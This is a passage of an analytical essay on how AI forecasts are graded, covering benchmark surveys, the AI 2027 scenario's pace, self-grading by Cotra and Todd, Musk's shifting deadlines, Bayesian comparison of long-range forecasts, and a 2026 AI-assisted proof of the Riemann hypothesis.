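| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
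| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The median forecast was good on the five tests and beat a forecast of no change on all of them. The margin was small on SWE-bench Verified, where the median forecast was 7 points too high and a forecast of no change from 71.7%, the score of OpenAI's new model o3, would have been 9 points too low. OpenAI announced o3 while the survey was open, so people who answered after the announcement had an advantage, especially on FrontierMath, where o3 raised the record from 2% to 24%.

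Respondents' revenue forecasts were far too low. The survey gave them an outdated starting figure, and Epoch AI estimates that the true one at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents reasoned that revenue would double or triple in a year. It grew almost fivefold, so carefully extending the trend from the correct figure would also have failed, since even a tripling gives only $19.2 billion. The same respondents overestimated public concern about AI, so they were not simply pessimistic about its importance.

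The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were in four areas. OpenAI abolished one of the four, and the answer to the other three questions was yes. The median respondent had given probabilities of 60%, 30% and 65%. Those give an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time, though three questions are far too few to judge anyone by. The 30% was for chemical, biological and nuclear risks, where many had doubted that AI could help a non-expert much.

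A good record of forecasting benchmark scores a year ahead is weak evidence about whose AGI date to trust. Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 scored about the same as those who expected them later. Epoch AI points out that two people can agree about next year's test scores and disagree about how much the tests matter. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, has argued for timelines of several decades without expecting test scores to stall. The Forecasting Research Institute likewise found no correlation between its participants' accuracy on the 38 questions and their views on the long-run risks to humanity.

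### Ranges that are too narrow

Overconfidence can sometimes be detected before any result is known. In late 2024 the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini asked readers thirty questions about AI in 2027 and 2030, to be answered with ranges they were 90% sure would contain the truth. One question asked what percentage of the human competitors AI would beat in a well-known programming contest, so anyone who had no idea could have answered "0 to 100". Carlini (2025) reports that the ranges were so narrow and so scattered that no possible answer lay inside more than half of them. At least half the respondents will therefore be wrong on this question whatever happens, when only about a tenth should be.

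Carlini found overconfidence on every question, and it arose because respondents confidently contradicted each other. A shared mistake can make a well-calibrated group do badly on one question, but it doesn't explain this pattern. People who expected AGI to take everyone's job were overconfident, and so were people who thought language models were a fad. Some respondents were 90% sure that the most valuable AI companies would be worth between $300 billion and $500 billion. For the programming contest, a few gave ranges that existing AI had probably already exceeded.

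### How fast reality is following *AI 2027*

The *AI 2027* scenario gives figures for many dates, so readers can compare its predicted pace with actual progress. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who both helped write the scenario, concluded in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the predicted pace.

OpenAI's market value shows how such a figure is calculated. The company was worth $300 billion when the scenario came out in April 2025 and $500 billion in October. In the scenario, the leading company reached $500 billion in June. The increase therefore took six months instead of two to three, a pace of 33% to 50% depending on the exact dates, where 100% means exactly on schedule. Lifland later gave the figure as 44%.

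The overall figure depends on the method of averaging. Seven of the fifteen numerical predictions concerned computing power, so a plain average would largely reflect the growth of data centres. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* therefore averaged within each category first and then across categories, which gave 58% to 66%. Averaging the individual predictions would have made the authors' own scenario look more accurate, with a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

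Another choice was which version of the forecast to use in grading the length of programming task, measured by the time a human expert needs, that AI can complete 80% of the time. Progress was 104% as fast as a typical path in the authors' 2025 model, but only 66% as fast as the curve on the graph they originally published, which contained an error. Readers who had relied on that graph would regard 66% as the fair grade.

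The scenario's rapid climb from automated programming to superintelligence fills 2027, which runs from about 21 to 33 months after publication. Dividing both figures by the pace of 0.65 gives 32 and 51 months, or late 2027 to mid-2029. The authors expected the growth of computing power and research staff to slow, so they moved the range to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

By July 2026 a preliminary update had raised the estimate to about 75%. The next month *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) put it between 70% and 90%, depending on the metrics and the averaging. By then the authors had removed some older predictions from the list, including the benchmark predictions for mid-2025. One of those, a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified, was a clear miss, since the best actual score was 74.5%. Part of the rise from 65% could therefore come from the new list, but some of it was real, because AI companies'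 revenue had risen well above the scenario's predictions.

Critics have questioned which predictions deserve weight. The blog Second Thoughts considered the most important one to be how much AI speeds up AI research, where progress was only 17% of the predicted pace in the forecasters' own table. Kokotajlo and Lifland replied that the figure was low mainly because they had lowered their estimate of the speed-up at the scenario's starting point, and that the rate of increase since then was close to what they had expected. That explanation is fair, but it also means that the scenario started from a mistaken view of the present. Critics also disputed the result for public attention to AI, the scenario's largest miss in August. The forecasters wondered whether they had picked a poor survey question, since AI seemed much more prominent to them. A reader answered that the survey was more trustworthy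 than their impression because they mostly meet people who care about AI, and Kokotajlo agreed that outsiders should trust the survey more.

The August review also marked most of the scenario's story for mid-2026 as a miss. In the scenario, China's government had merged the country's AI projects by then, but there was no sign that it had done so.

### Cotra and Todd grade themselves

The forecaster Ajeya Cotra came third in the 2025 survey, but her own review of that year in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence is unflattering. She had overestimated progress on almost every benchmark and had expected revenue of about $17 billion. In January 2026 she published new forecasts, including some for ten tasks, an easier and a harder one in each of five areas. She gave AI about an 80% chance of managing each easier task by the end of the year and about a 20% chance of managing each harder one.

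She scored them on 13 August, in Planned Obsolescence (2026). Of the easier tasks, AI had clearly completed two: playing a Pokémon game as well as a ten-year-old and solving the hardest problem at the 2026 mathematical olympiad. It had probably completed a third, making a simple visual novel, a kind of story game, and seemed close to making a coherent four-minute film. She couldn't tell whether AI could organise a child's birthday party, because it seemed to have all the necessary abilities but nobody had demonstrated it. AI had failed at four of the harder tasks, and was nowhere near organising a wedding for a hundred guests. The remaining harder task was to write a publishable paper in mathematics or theoretical computer science from scratch. AI had proved more than a dozen open results in the months before, but readers doubted that it could explain them well enough for a journal, so she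 called the case ambiguous, though she thought the forecast "beaten in spirit".

Cotra concluded that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted, based on how early in the year the successes came and on her numerical forecasts. In January she had predicted that by December AI would have an even chance of completing programming tasks that take an expert 24 hours. By early March, in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), she already considered her software forecasts much too conservative. The number of successes alone doesn't show faster progress. If AI made no further progress on her ten tasks by December, it would have done about three of the five easier ones and at most one of the harder ones, whereas her probabilities implied four and one. She also cautions that she picked the tasks partly because they were easy to specify, and such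 tasks also tend to be easier for AI.

Todd compares more groups. In August 2025 he joined an expert panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute and predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, which was higher than most of the panel expected. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. The enthusiasts in AI Digest's survey predicted FrontierMath scores much more accurately. Eight months before Todd's forecast, their median forecast for the end of 2025 was 40%.

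The panel's experts made an even larger error on LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of hard programming problems. Their median forecast was 14% for 2026 and 33% for the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that an OpenAI model scored 33% soon after the survey closed. Todd had forecast 23% for the end of 2026, and puts the actual figure for the end of 2025 at 53%.

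Todd's other forecasts did better. Most of the panel expected AI to handle three-hour programming tasks with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, a level it reached in April. Todd had said six hours, which seemed on track in October. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined revenue rate of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and by Todd's figures they passed $100 billion in July. Todd's own median of $225 billion for the leading companies may have been too high. Three of the five panel forecasts fell within Todd's stated ranges, and the other two were far too low.

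Todd blames two mistakes. First, AI progress had sped up in 2024, and Todd set many forecasts between the old trend and the new one. Second, Todd treated equal gains in percentage points on a benchmark as equal progress. At low scores, progress tends to follow a logarithmic curve, where going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%, so a test can look hopeless for AI a year or two before it is nearly solved.

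Todd's rule of thumb for company leaders is that what they said would happen in six months usually took six to eighteen months. Amodei's prediction about Anthropic's code fits this rule, as it came true after about eighteen months. The rule rests on weaker evidence than the panel results, because the leaders did not answer a common set of questions and seldom gave probabilities.

### Why lists of famous predictions look so different

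Jessica Taylor reviews AI predictions every year, and her results seem to contradict all this. In *2025 in AI predictions* she evaluates twelve predictions about 2025 and concludes that they mostly overestimated AI. She rates ten as false or probably false. Nine of those were overestimates, and the tenth, her own from 2023, was an underestimate. She rates one other as partly correct and only one, a sceptical prediction by Gary Marcus, as simply correct. The AI Forecast Ledger gives much the same impression.

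One reason, which Taylor herself gives, is that people who make notable predictions about the near future tend to expect AI to be impressive soon. She calls her list a convenience sample, meaning that she used the predictions she happened to find. Suppose a hundred people forecast a test score, with their forecasts spread evenly between 10% and 60%, and the score turns out to be 40%. Sixty of them guessed too low. If a reviewer collects only the forecasts above 50%, because those made the news, every forecast in the collection is too high. The typical famous forecast can therefore be too high in a year when most forecasters guessed too low.

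Most entries on such lists predict that something will happen by a certain date, and a claim like that can fail only by being too early. Someone who expected the event much later doesn't appear on the list. For example, the ledger's single success, a prediction that AI would win olympiad gold by 2025, counts as one hit for one person. Superforecasters in the tournament had given the same event a 2.3% chance, which was a large error by dozens of people. A forecast of a quantity, such as a test score or a company's revenue, can miss in either direction, so it is much better at revealing excessive caution.

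The subjects differ too. Tournaments and surveys mostly ask about benchmarks and revenue, where progress has been fast and the figures are public. The failed predictions on Taylor's list include AGI by the end of 2025, AI smarter than any human, and an AI agent called Manus that would replace half of all white-collar jobs within six months. For these to come true, AI would have to do nearly everything well, and for the predictions about jobs, employers would also have to reorganise their work. Forecasters who expected little effect on the wider economy have been right so far, including Todd and most others on the panel, who predicted that most of it would carry on as normal for a while.

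The oldest evidence is also about AGI. Sarma and colleagues cite a finding by Stuart Armstrong, Kaj Sotala and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh that forecasters have tended to place AGI 15 to 25 years away, regardless of when they were writing. The early forecasters were certainly too optimistic, and they couldn't have learned much from the result because it was due decades later.

Finally, the reviews cover different periods, which affects how forecasts are judged. Taylor was judging 2025, when the enthusiasts' benchmark forecasts were about right. Todd wrote ten months into 2026, after AI's rapid advance in mathematics. The AI developer Aidan McLau had given a 60% chance of a Millennium Prize solution in 2025, which didn't happen. In a December 2024 survey that Todd cites, more than a thousand AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve such a problem. Todd dates the solution to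 September 2026, which makes McLau about nine months early and the researchers' median about 28 years late. Yet only McLau's forecast counts as a failure on a list of predictions due in 2025.

For planning, how far off a forecast was usually matters more than whether it was scored right or wrong. A company that believed McLau would have prepared for AI mathematicians a little too soon, while one that believed the median researcher would not have prepared at all. For jobs, however, an employer who dismissed half the office staff in 2025 because of the Manus prediction would have made a much worse mistake than one who waited.

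### Who does the grading

Forecasters who grade themselves know what they meant and have the original notes, but they also want to have been right. The State of AI Report has graded some of its own predictions generously. In 2021 it predicted that a small model would match the best score on an image-recognition test, 90.88%, with a tenth of the parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). It later counted this as a hit because a Google model had scored 89.53% with about a fifth of the parameters. In 2023 it predicted that a large AI company would acquire a chip company. The following year it broadened the wording to "acquires or builds" and recorded another hit. It also gave partial credit to a prediction about an investigation during the 2024 US election, with the comment "Not yet, but there's still time".

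Readers can easily criticise these marks because the report publishes its wording, its reasons and the change of wording. It also gives its success rate as 48% if only full hits count and 57% if a partial hit counts as half. How partial hits are counted matters most over a single year. The ten forecasts for 2026 produced two hits, five partial hits and three misses, so the success rate is 20% if partial hits count for nothing and 70% if they count in full. Without probabilities or a baseline, none of these rates shows how skilled the writers are.

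Self-graders can also be hard on themselves, as Taylor was with her own prediction and Lifland and Kokotajlo were in their choice of average. But people who publish a self-assessment may well be more honest than most. Forecasters who did badly can skip the review, and readers will rarely notice. Published self-assessments are therefore a biased sample, even if every mark in them is fair.

Outside graders have less to defend, but they choose which predictions to grade and may misread them, as happened in the ledger with Hinton's remark about radiologists. They also need an audience, and a confident prediction that failed makes a better story than a cautious one that came true. *Situational Awareness* (2026), a forum post, shows how a grader can limit these problems. It grades a well-known essay of the same name, which had predicted AGI by 2027. Two years on, the grader rated three of the essay's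 major predictions on track, one clearly wrong (that open-source models would fade), two open and two too early to grade. For each verdict, the grader wrote down in advance what evidence would reverse it, so readers can check later whether the grader kept to the same standard.

Cotra left much of the grading to two AI models, Fable and Sol. They agreed on several tasks but disagreed about the birthday party. Fable judged that it had probably happened somewhere without anyone documenting it. Fable also judged at first that AI had managed the short film, but when Cotra asked the models for the best examples, they found only simpler scenes, such as fish swimming. AI models can search far more evidence than a person would, but someone still has to check whether the examples meet the criteria.

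Tournaments have the strongest design, because the organisers fix the questions and the scoring before anyone knows the answers. Their weakness is that organisers prefer questions about whatever they can measure, which favours benchmarks, and even then good questions are hard to write. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's* (2025), a forum post, criticises a question about slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030 that the institute put to its expert panel. Panel members had to predict what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario as the best description when the time came. The institute then reported these percentages as if they were the probabilities of the scenarios. Someone who is certain that progress will be slow, but expects 30% of the panel to judge it otherwise, would answer 70% for slow progress and appear to have doubts.

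Tournaments are also slow, and they cover only the people who agree to enter. The institute published its scores three years after the forecasts, and its next large group of questions settles in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. Altman, Musk and Marcus can't be compared with either group unless they answer the same questions. An organiser could send the questions to prominent forecasters before each tournament and publish the replies, along with the names of those who didn't respond.

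## Judging predictions with no date or a distant one

Tournaments and surveys work because many of their questions can be settled within a few years, but many well-known statements about AI can't be. Some have no date, such as the claim that machines will "eventually" outthink people, or that they never will. Others have a date so distant that nobody will have to answer for it. Some speakers name a near date and replace it with a later one when it passes. Careful forecasters often spread their probability over several decades, so almost nothing that happens next year counts strongly against their forecasts.

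Someone who says that AI will never match people has to give a probability of almost zero for every date, so a grader can score them each year. Their scores will be nearly perfect until AI does match people, if it ever does, and then terrible. Saying that AI will "eventually" match people is empty, because it fits any probability for any date. A grader can't score it until the event happens, and even then it deserves little credit.

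A distant date can be precise and still useless for accountability. In 2016 researchers at Oxford and Yale polled hundreds of academics and industry leaders. According to Fortune (2022), they predicted that AI would do every task at least as well as people by 2060 and take over all human jobs by 2136. Nobody who answered is likely to be alive in 2136. A date is too distant if the forecaster will no longer have a reputation to lose by then, which may be five years away for a company leader and thirty for a young researcher.

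### Elon Musk's moving deadline

Elon Musk replied to that survey in June 2017, writing that AI would match people at every task "probably closer to 2030 to 2040". The Independent reported that in July 2020 he told the New York Times that AI would be "vastly smarter than humans" in less than five years.

In March 2024 Musk posted that AI would "probably be smarter than any single human next year", according to *Elon Musk* (2024), from the news site Inquirer. In an April interview he said "probably around the end of next year", according to Morris (2024). Morris's article, *Elon Musk predicts AI will be smarter than humans by next year*, adds that Musk had earlier predicted full AGI for 2029. Futurism's *Smarter Than Elon* quotes a looser answer from the same interview, "probably next year, within two years". A fair grader should use the later deadline, April 2026.

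In 2025, Musk said that digital superintelligence might arrive that year and, if not, "next year for sure" (*2025 in AI predictions*). At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, he said that AI might be smarter than any human by the end of the year (Akram, *Elon Musk at Davos 2026*, 2026), with "no later than next year" as his outer limit (NDTV, 2026). On 31 August he promised AI that could do "anything digital" at a superhuman level by the end of 2027 (post reproduced in Gary Marcus, *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, 2026). In September he wrote that AI would "beat all fields" by then "or maybe 2028, at the latest" (Mehta, *Elon Musk Says AI Could Master Every Field By 2028*, 2026).

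| Statement | Event | Date given | Wait from the statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2017 | Any task, as well as people | 2030 to 2040 | 13 to 23 years |
| July 2020 | Vastly smarter than humans | Before mid-2025 | Under 5 years |
| April 2024 | Smarter than any one human | End of 2025, or April 2026 | 20 to 24 months |
| During 2025 | Smarter than any human at anything | End of 2026 at the latest | 1 to 2 years |
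| January 2026 | Smarter than any human | End of 2026, or 2027 | 11 to 23 months |
| August 2026 | Superhuman at anything digital | End of 2027 | 16 months |
| September 2026 | Beats all fields | End of 2027, or 2028 | 15 to 27 months |

Mehta and Marcus read this series in opposite ways. Mehta writes that Musk's timeline "keeps shrinking" and that he brought the date forward again at Davos. Marcus, who offered to bet against both the 2024 and the August 2026 predictions, says that Musk quietly pushed the date back. The table supports Marcus for the years since 2024. Musk's predicted date moved much earlier between 2017 and 2024, but it has since moved from the end of 2025 to the end of 2026. Since April 2024 he has always put the event one to two years away.

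Musk's dates for AI that exceeds all of humanity combined have moved too. In April 2024 he expected it within five years, and at Davos he said 2030 or 2031, "call it 5 years from now". In July 2026 he said it may happen within five years, according to The Economist's *Elon Musk gives future-gazing vision for humanity*.

Musk's wording changes from one statement to the next, but he has in effect conceded that his prediction for 2025 was wrong. In January 2026 he said that AI might become smarter than any human by the end of the year, which implies that it wasn't already.

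Moving a date isn't always a fault. Suppose someone thinks an event has a 50% chance of happening in any given year, however long people have already waited. Their median date is always a year away, so it moves whenever a year passes without the event. That isn't a mistake as long as they say 50%. If they say "for sure" instead, they are wrong after one year without the event. Even at 50%, four such years in a row would happen only about 6% of the time (0.5⁴), so by then a reader should doubt the estimate.

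A grader should treat each new date as a new forecast and keep the old one on the list with its result. Otherwise, a speaker who keeps moving the date will never have a failed prediction on record. Musk's seven statements are also nearly the same prediction, so a grader shouldn't count them as seven separate tests. If AI beats humans in all fields by the end of 2027, his 2024 date will still have been much closer than the survey's 2060.

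### "Decades away"

Sceptics also have a moving deadline, which is harder to notice because the words stay the same. In 2025 the computer scientist Andrew Ng said that AI able to do any intellectual task a person can do was "still decades away or longer". If "decades" means at least two, the earliest date was 2045. If Ng says the same in 2030, the earliest date will move to 2050.

The phrase does expose Ng to some risk, because he would be wrong if AGI arrived in 2030. But no one could confirm his forecast before 2045. "Or longer" also removes any upper limit, so a late arrival can never prove the forecast wrong. *AI as Normal Technology* makes a similar claim about AI's effects, which it expects to transform the economy and society slowly, "on the timescale of decades". A grader would have to decide how large an effect counts as a transformation before judging whether one had come sooner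 than predicted.

Ranges are better because they can be wrong in either direction. In 2025 the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever gave a range of "five to twenty years" for AI that learns as well as a human, so he would be wrong if it arrived before 2030 or had not arrived by 2045. A range still needs a probability, as Amodei's "three to six months" did.

Sceptics can also redefine the predicted event without changing the date. Someone may say that a task requires real intelligence and then, once a machine does it, decide that the task never required any. As with Musk, the remedy is to write down the definition along with the date, and to keep the old definition on the record if it changes.

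Some people who expect slow change do give figures. *2025 in AI predictions* quotes Guive Assadi, who gave a less than 30% chance that US unemployment would stay above 10% for any six months in the next five years. Ege Erdil gave about a 30% chance that remote work would be fully automated within ten years. Forecasts like these can count against the people who made them within a normal career, which a forecast of "decades away" seldom does.

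### A probability spread over decades

The blogger Scott Alexander, who worked on *AI 2027*, published his own forecast in *My AI Opinions* in June 2026. He defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. He gives it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045, which leaves 25% for later dates and never. He doesn't say whether "by 2027" means the start or the end of the year. The end is the more natural reading, since the start was only about six months away and his most likely scenario has AGI in 2031.

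His definition concerns what AI could do, so normal employment at the end of 2027 wouldn't prove him wrong. Alexander expects a delay between AI that could do 90% of these jobs and AI that actually does half of them, and he sees only a 50% chance that it will be under ten years. A grader would have to test the ability directly, for example by giving AI a sample of real jobs.

Suppose Alexander gives AGI a 25% chance of arriving by the end of 2027, a rival gives it 5%, and the year ends without it. Alexander gave that outcome 75% and the rival gave it 95%. The likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable the outcome was on one view than on the other, is 0.95/0.75 = 1.27 in the rival's favour. A reader who had found the two equally credible should now favour the rival only slightly, by 56% to 44%. If AGI did arrive by then, the ratio would be 0.25/0.05 = 5 in Alexander's favour,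 and the reader should favour him by 83% to 17%.

Waiting longer helps less than one might expect. The rival in this table gives AGI 5%, 15% and 30% by Alexander's three dates:

| No AGI by the end of | Alexander's probability of that | Rival's probability of that | Ratio for the rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 75% | 95% | 1.27 |
| 2034 | 50% | 85% | 1.7 |
| 2045 | 25% | 70% | 2.8 |

After more than nineteen years without AGI, the rival would still lead Alexander by odds of less than three to one. By contrast, someone who had given 90% to AGI by the end of 2025 would have lost to a rival at 5% by 9.5 to one when that one date passed. It's fair for Alexander to spread his forecast out, and he has less to lose because he claimed less. But readers can't learn much about his judgement, or his rival's, from the passage of time alone.

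### Ways to check sooner

If each question gives a ratio of 1.27, it takes about ten independent questions to reach odds of ten to one, which is why it helps to ask about earlier events as well as the final one. In November 2026 Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo debated how likely it was that an intelligence explosion (rapid self-reinforcing progress that produces AI more competent than any human expert) would happen before 2029. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, puts Erdil's estimate at around 20% and Kokotajlo's above 50%. If 2029 begins without an intelligence explosion, the ratio favors Erdil by at least 1.6 (0.8/0.5), and if one happens before then, it favors Kokotajlo by at least 2.5 (0.5/0.2).

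The two also made predictions for 2027. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence. Erdil expects AI that can beat any video game on the online store Steam and control robots well enough to fold laundry at roughly human speed. Erdil's milestones are easy to check, but they may not show which forecaster is right. A superintelligence could presumably beat the games too, so both forecasters would have expected that result. A milestone helps to decide between two views only if the two sides give it different probabilities and state them beforehand.

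A conditional forecast gives the probability of one event if another happens. For example, Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* that Christiano, an AI safety researcher, sees a one in three chance that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government will exist within a year, provided that AI development doesn't slow down. If it doesn't slow down and no such system exists by November 2027, the result will favour a sceptic who said 1% over Christiano by a ratio of about 1.5 (99% to 67%). If it does slow down, the forecast lapses and neither side gains. The two could also disagree about whether a few months' delay at one company counts as a slowdown.

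Alexander's figures have the same weakness. His dates assume no catastrophe such as a nuclear war and no international pause on AI research. Yet he gives a 40% chance that the United States and China will agree to a well-designed pause before AI becomes too powerful for humans to stop, so by his own numbers there is a substantial chance that some of his dates will never be graded. He also gives a 15% chance of successful negotiations if the US decided today that it wanted a pause, which he admits is "kind of a crazy hypothetical". One fix is to give a probability for the condition too. Multiplying the two probabilities gives an ordinary forecast that both things will happen, which a grader can score whether or not the condition is met.

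Another method scores people on how well they predict a later panel's opinion. An organiser could ask forecasters today what probability a panel of experts will give in 2030 to AGI by 2045, and then score them in 2030 instead of waiting until 2045. This works if the panel will know much more by then. But it rewards people for predicting which opinions will be fashionable among experts, so a forecaster who spots a mistake in the experts' thinking and answers accordingly will lose points unless the experts also notice it by 2030. Readers may also mistake a prediction about the panel for a prediction about AI, as with the Forecasting Research Institute's question on slow, moderate and rapid progress.

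### What a change of mind should look like

Readers can check a forecaster's revisions without waiting to see whether the predicted event happens. Someone who gives an event a 30% chance today but expects to say 60% next year already has a reason to say more than 30%. Today's probability should equal the average of the probabilities the forecaster might hold later, weighted by how likely each one is.

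Alexander, for example, gives AGI a 25% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 and a 50% chance by 2034. If it arrives by the end of 2027, his probability for "by 2034" will rise to 100%. If it doesn't, and he learns nothing else, that probability should fall to 33%, because 25 of the remaining 75 percentage points lie between 2027 and 2034. The fall is more likely than the rise but smaller, so his expected probability is still 50% (0.25 × 100% + 0.75 × 33%). Nobody should be able to predict that a coherent forecaster will move up or down on average.

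A long run of small falls can therefore be sound while nothing happens, but a long run of rises before the event is more suspicious. Each uneventful month should lower the probability a little, so the news must have repeatedly outweighed that effect. The most likely explanation is that the forecaster reacts too little to each surprise. Todd admitted setting forecasts between the old trend and the new one, which is an example of this error. Or the forecaster may say only what the audience will accept, and revise the forecast as the audience's views change. One drifting forecast isn't enough to tell either of these from bad luck, but luck is less likely if the same drift appears across many separate questions. A forecaster who notices the drift should keep revising the forecast until they can no longer guess the direction of the next revision.

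This rule applies to the probability of an event by a fixed date, but not to the median year, which moves later as time passes without the event. If 2027 ends without AGI and Alexander learns nothing else, his median should move from 2034 to about 2040, assuming he spreads the probability evenly between 2034 and 2045. Readers can work that out now, so a new median of 2040 in January 2028 wouldn't be an evasion. Musk has never published figures that would allow the same check.

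The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel openly revised his timeline in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (13 November 2026). He writes that earlier in the year he would probably have put superintelligence "at least the better part of a decade" away. He now expects AI that matches the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. He expects AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and plausibly as early as 2027. He attributes the change to three months of debates and to AI's progress in fields where a computer can verify the answer.

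This is much easier to judge than a new date on its own, because Patel states the old view, the new view and the reasons. He also had something to lose, because he had spent a year and a half arguing that models' inability to learn on the job limits their usefulness, as he recalled eleven days later in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026). But he still hasn't given a probability.

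Another test is whether a forecaster's older predictions change along with the newer ones. In 2025 Patel gave 2028 as his median for AI that could do his small business's taxes as well as a competent manager, from start to finish, including chasing missing receipts. Someone who comes to expect AI to match the best AI researchers and experts much sooner than they had thought should usually move the date for taxes too, or explain why AI would find chasing receipts harder than doing research.

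Many people revised their forecasts in the same weeks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, covers new forecasts from Patel, Christiano and the group behind *AI 2027*, and traces many of the revisions to a report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The revisions are far from independent because so many of them share this source.

Claims about what someone used to think also need checking. Sam Altman said in September 2026 that a year earlier he had not thought superintelligence was on a short-term path, but that now "it may happen". Marcus complained that the interviewer hadn't compared this with Altman's earlier claims, including one that GPT-5 could do anything a person with a PhD could. Alexander says that he has not changed his mind since *AI 2027*. At that time he described his median as "later in the 2020s or early 2030s", and 2034 is at or just beyond the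 end of that range. In 2025 he also said that AI would be able to replace more than half of humans within five years. This doesn't clearly conflict with his later statement, because half of humans and 90% of knowledge-work jobs are different thresholds. Readers would need dated probabilities for a fixed definition to tell whether his view has changed.

### Predicting the end without the path

All these methods depend on the assumption that someone who knows where AI is heading should also know something about the next few years. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that advanced AI is likely to destroy humanity, rejects that assumption because he thinks an end state can be easier to predict than the path to it. People could have worked out from physics that humans would one day be able to send a probe to the Moon, long before anyone could say when, or what rockets would be able to do five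 years later. He says that he has no special insight into what AI will do from month to month, and that a lack of successful short-term predictions is therefore no evidence against his view of the outcome.

The argument came up in a long written debate with Christiano, who expected AI progress to be fairly smooth. Christiano wanted specific bets, but Yudkowsky preferred that Christiano list many concrete predictions that followed from smooth progress. Yudkowsky expected progress to be more erratic, so he was willing to bet against the list as a whole, even if he had no rival prediction for any single item.

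Critics reply that this leaves nothing to check before the end, and that nobody will be left to check if the end is human extinction. They also object that the proposed test puts all the risk on Christiano, who has to make the predictions while Yudkowsky judges them. They doubt that people can learn much about AI from a theory that doesn't change their expectations for the next five years.

Yudkowsky is right that some outcomes are easier to predict than the route to them. But people could trust the laws of motion for a Moon probe because those laws had already passed many other tests, such as predicting the orbits of planets. He needs a comparably tested theory of intelligence, and the Moon analogy doesn't supply one.

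His proposed test could still be fair if both sides gave probabilities. Suppose Christiano listed twenty independent predictions at 80% each, and Yudkowsky gave each 60%. If twelve came true, the result would favour Yudkowsky by about 8 to 1. If sixteen came true, it would favour Christiano by about 6 to 1. Yudkowsky wouldn't have to know which predictions would fail, only roughly how many. In practice, AI forecasts tend to fail together, so the evidence would be weaker than these odds suggest.

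### How the Riemann hypothesis overtook its forecast

The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, was one of the most famous unsolved problems in mathematics until the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's model Claude proved it in November 2026. Yudkowsky wrote that forecasters "still had Riemann at 2035 one week earlier".

That report is accurate, with some qualifications. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, reproduces the Metaculus forecast from just before the announcement, which was about 2035, down from the 2040s in July. Mowshowitz cautions that many users don't update their forecasts continuously, so an up-to-date figure would have been somewhat earlier than 2035, but still well after 2026. A central date of 2035 also leaves some probability for earlier years, and nobody can calculate how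 badly the crowd scored without the full distribution.

The crowd had moved in the right direction since July, but far too slowly. Alpöge's chronology of the advances behind the proof begins with a result that OpenAI announced on 6 October and ends on 16 November, so the last stretch took about six weeks. Claude did no better. In an exchange that Mowshowitz describes, it gave a 0.05% chance that this kind of effort would succeed within a 40-day window, and called anything above 0.5% "badly miscalibrated". Giving 0.05% to something that then happens earns a log score of −7.6, much worse than the −4.6 for giving 99% to something that doesn't. Claude later recognised that its biggest mistake was failing to treat the question itself as a hint that the proof might already exist.

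The case also shows the problem with scoring people on a later panel's view. If forecasters had been asked in July what date Metaculus would give in mid-November, the best-scoring answer would have been 2035. Anyone who answered 2026 because they expected a proof that year would have looked foolish until the week of the announcement.

The proof gives Yudkowsky part of an answer to his critics. He says that for three decades people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance, more often than any other result, as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. With earlier successes, a sceptic could suspect that AI was solving whichever famous problems happened to be easy for it. Yudkowsky argues that the same methods should make AI very good at anything with a definite test, including improving AI. Someone who doubts that last step can accept the proof without changing their view of the danger.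 For the warning sign to be a real test, each side would have had to say beforehand how likely its view made the proof.

The proof probably also settles Todd's 7% forecast for AI solving a Millennium Prize-level problem, since the hypothesis is a Millennium Prize problem and the community behind the proof-checking language Lean has verified the result. A strict grader might still ask whether "AI solves" allows for a human partner. Alpöge chose the approach but says that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

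P versus NP, another Millennium problem, is the question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solution it can quickly check. On real-money markets, the chance of a resolution before 2028 rose from about 5% to above 50% in a week. Mowshowitz called the jump an overreaction, but he also thought that 5% had been too low and that the new prices for 2029, 2030 and 2035 were still too low.

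## Writing a bet on AI that can be settled

People who disagree about an event years away can still agree now on what would count as it happening, and a bet gives both sides a reason to define it carefully. On 14 August 2026 the economist Benjamin Moll proposed a bet on X about whether AI would soon bring explosive economic growth. The philosopher William MacAskill replied with terms the same day, others joined in, and by 16 August five people had a deal. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out the terms. MacAskill, the AI researcher Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen win if US output per person grows by at least 15% within a single year by the end of 2033, and Moll and Andrew Ho win if it doesn't. The fast-growth side is risking $60,000 in total and the other side $240,000.

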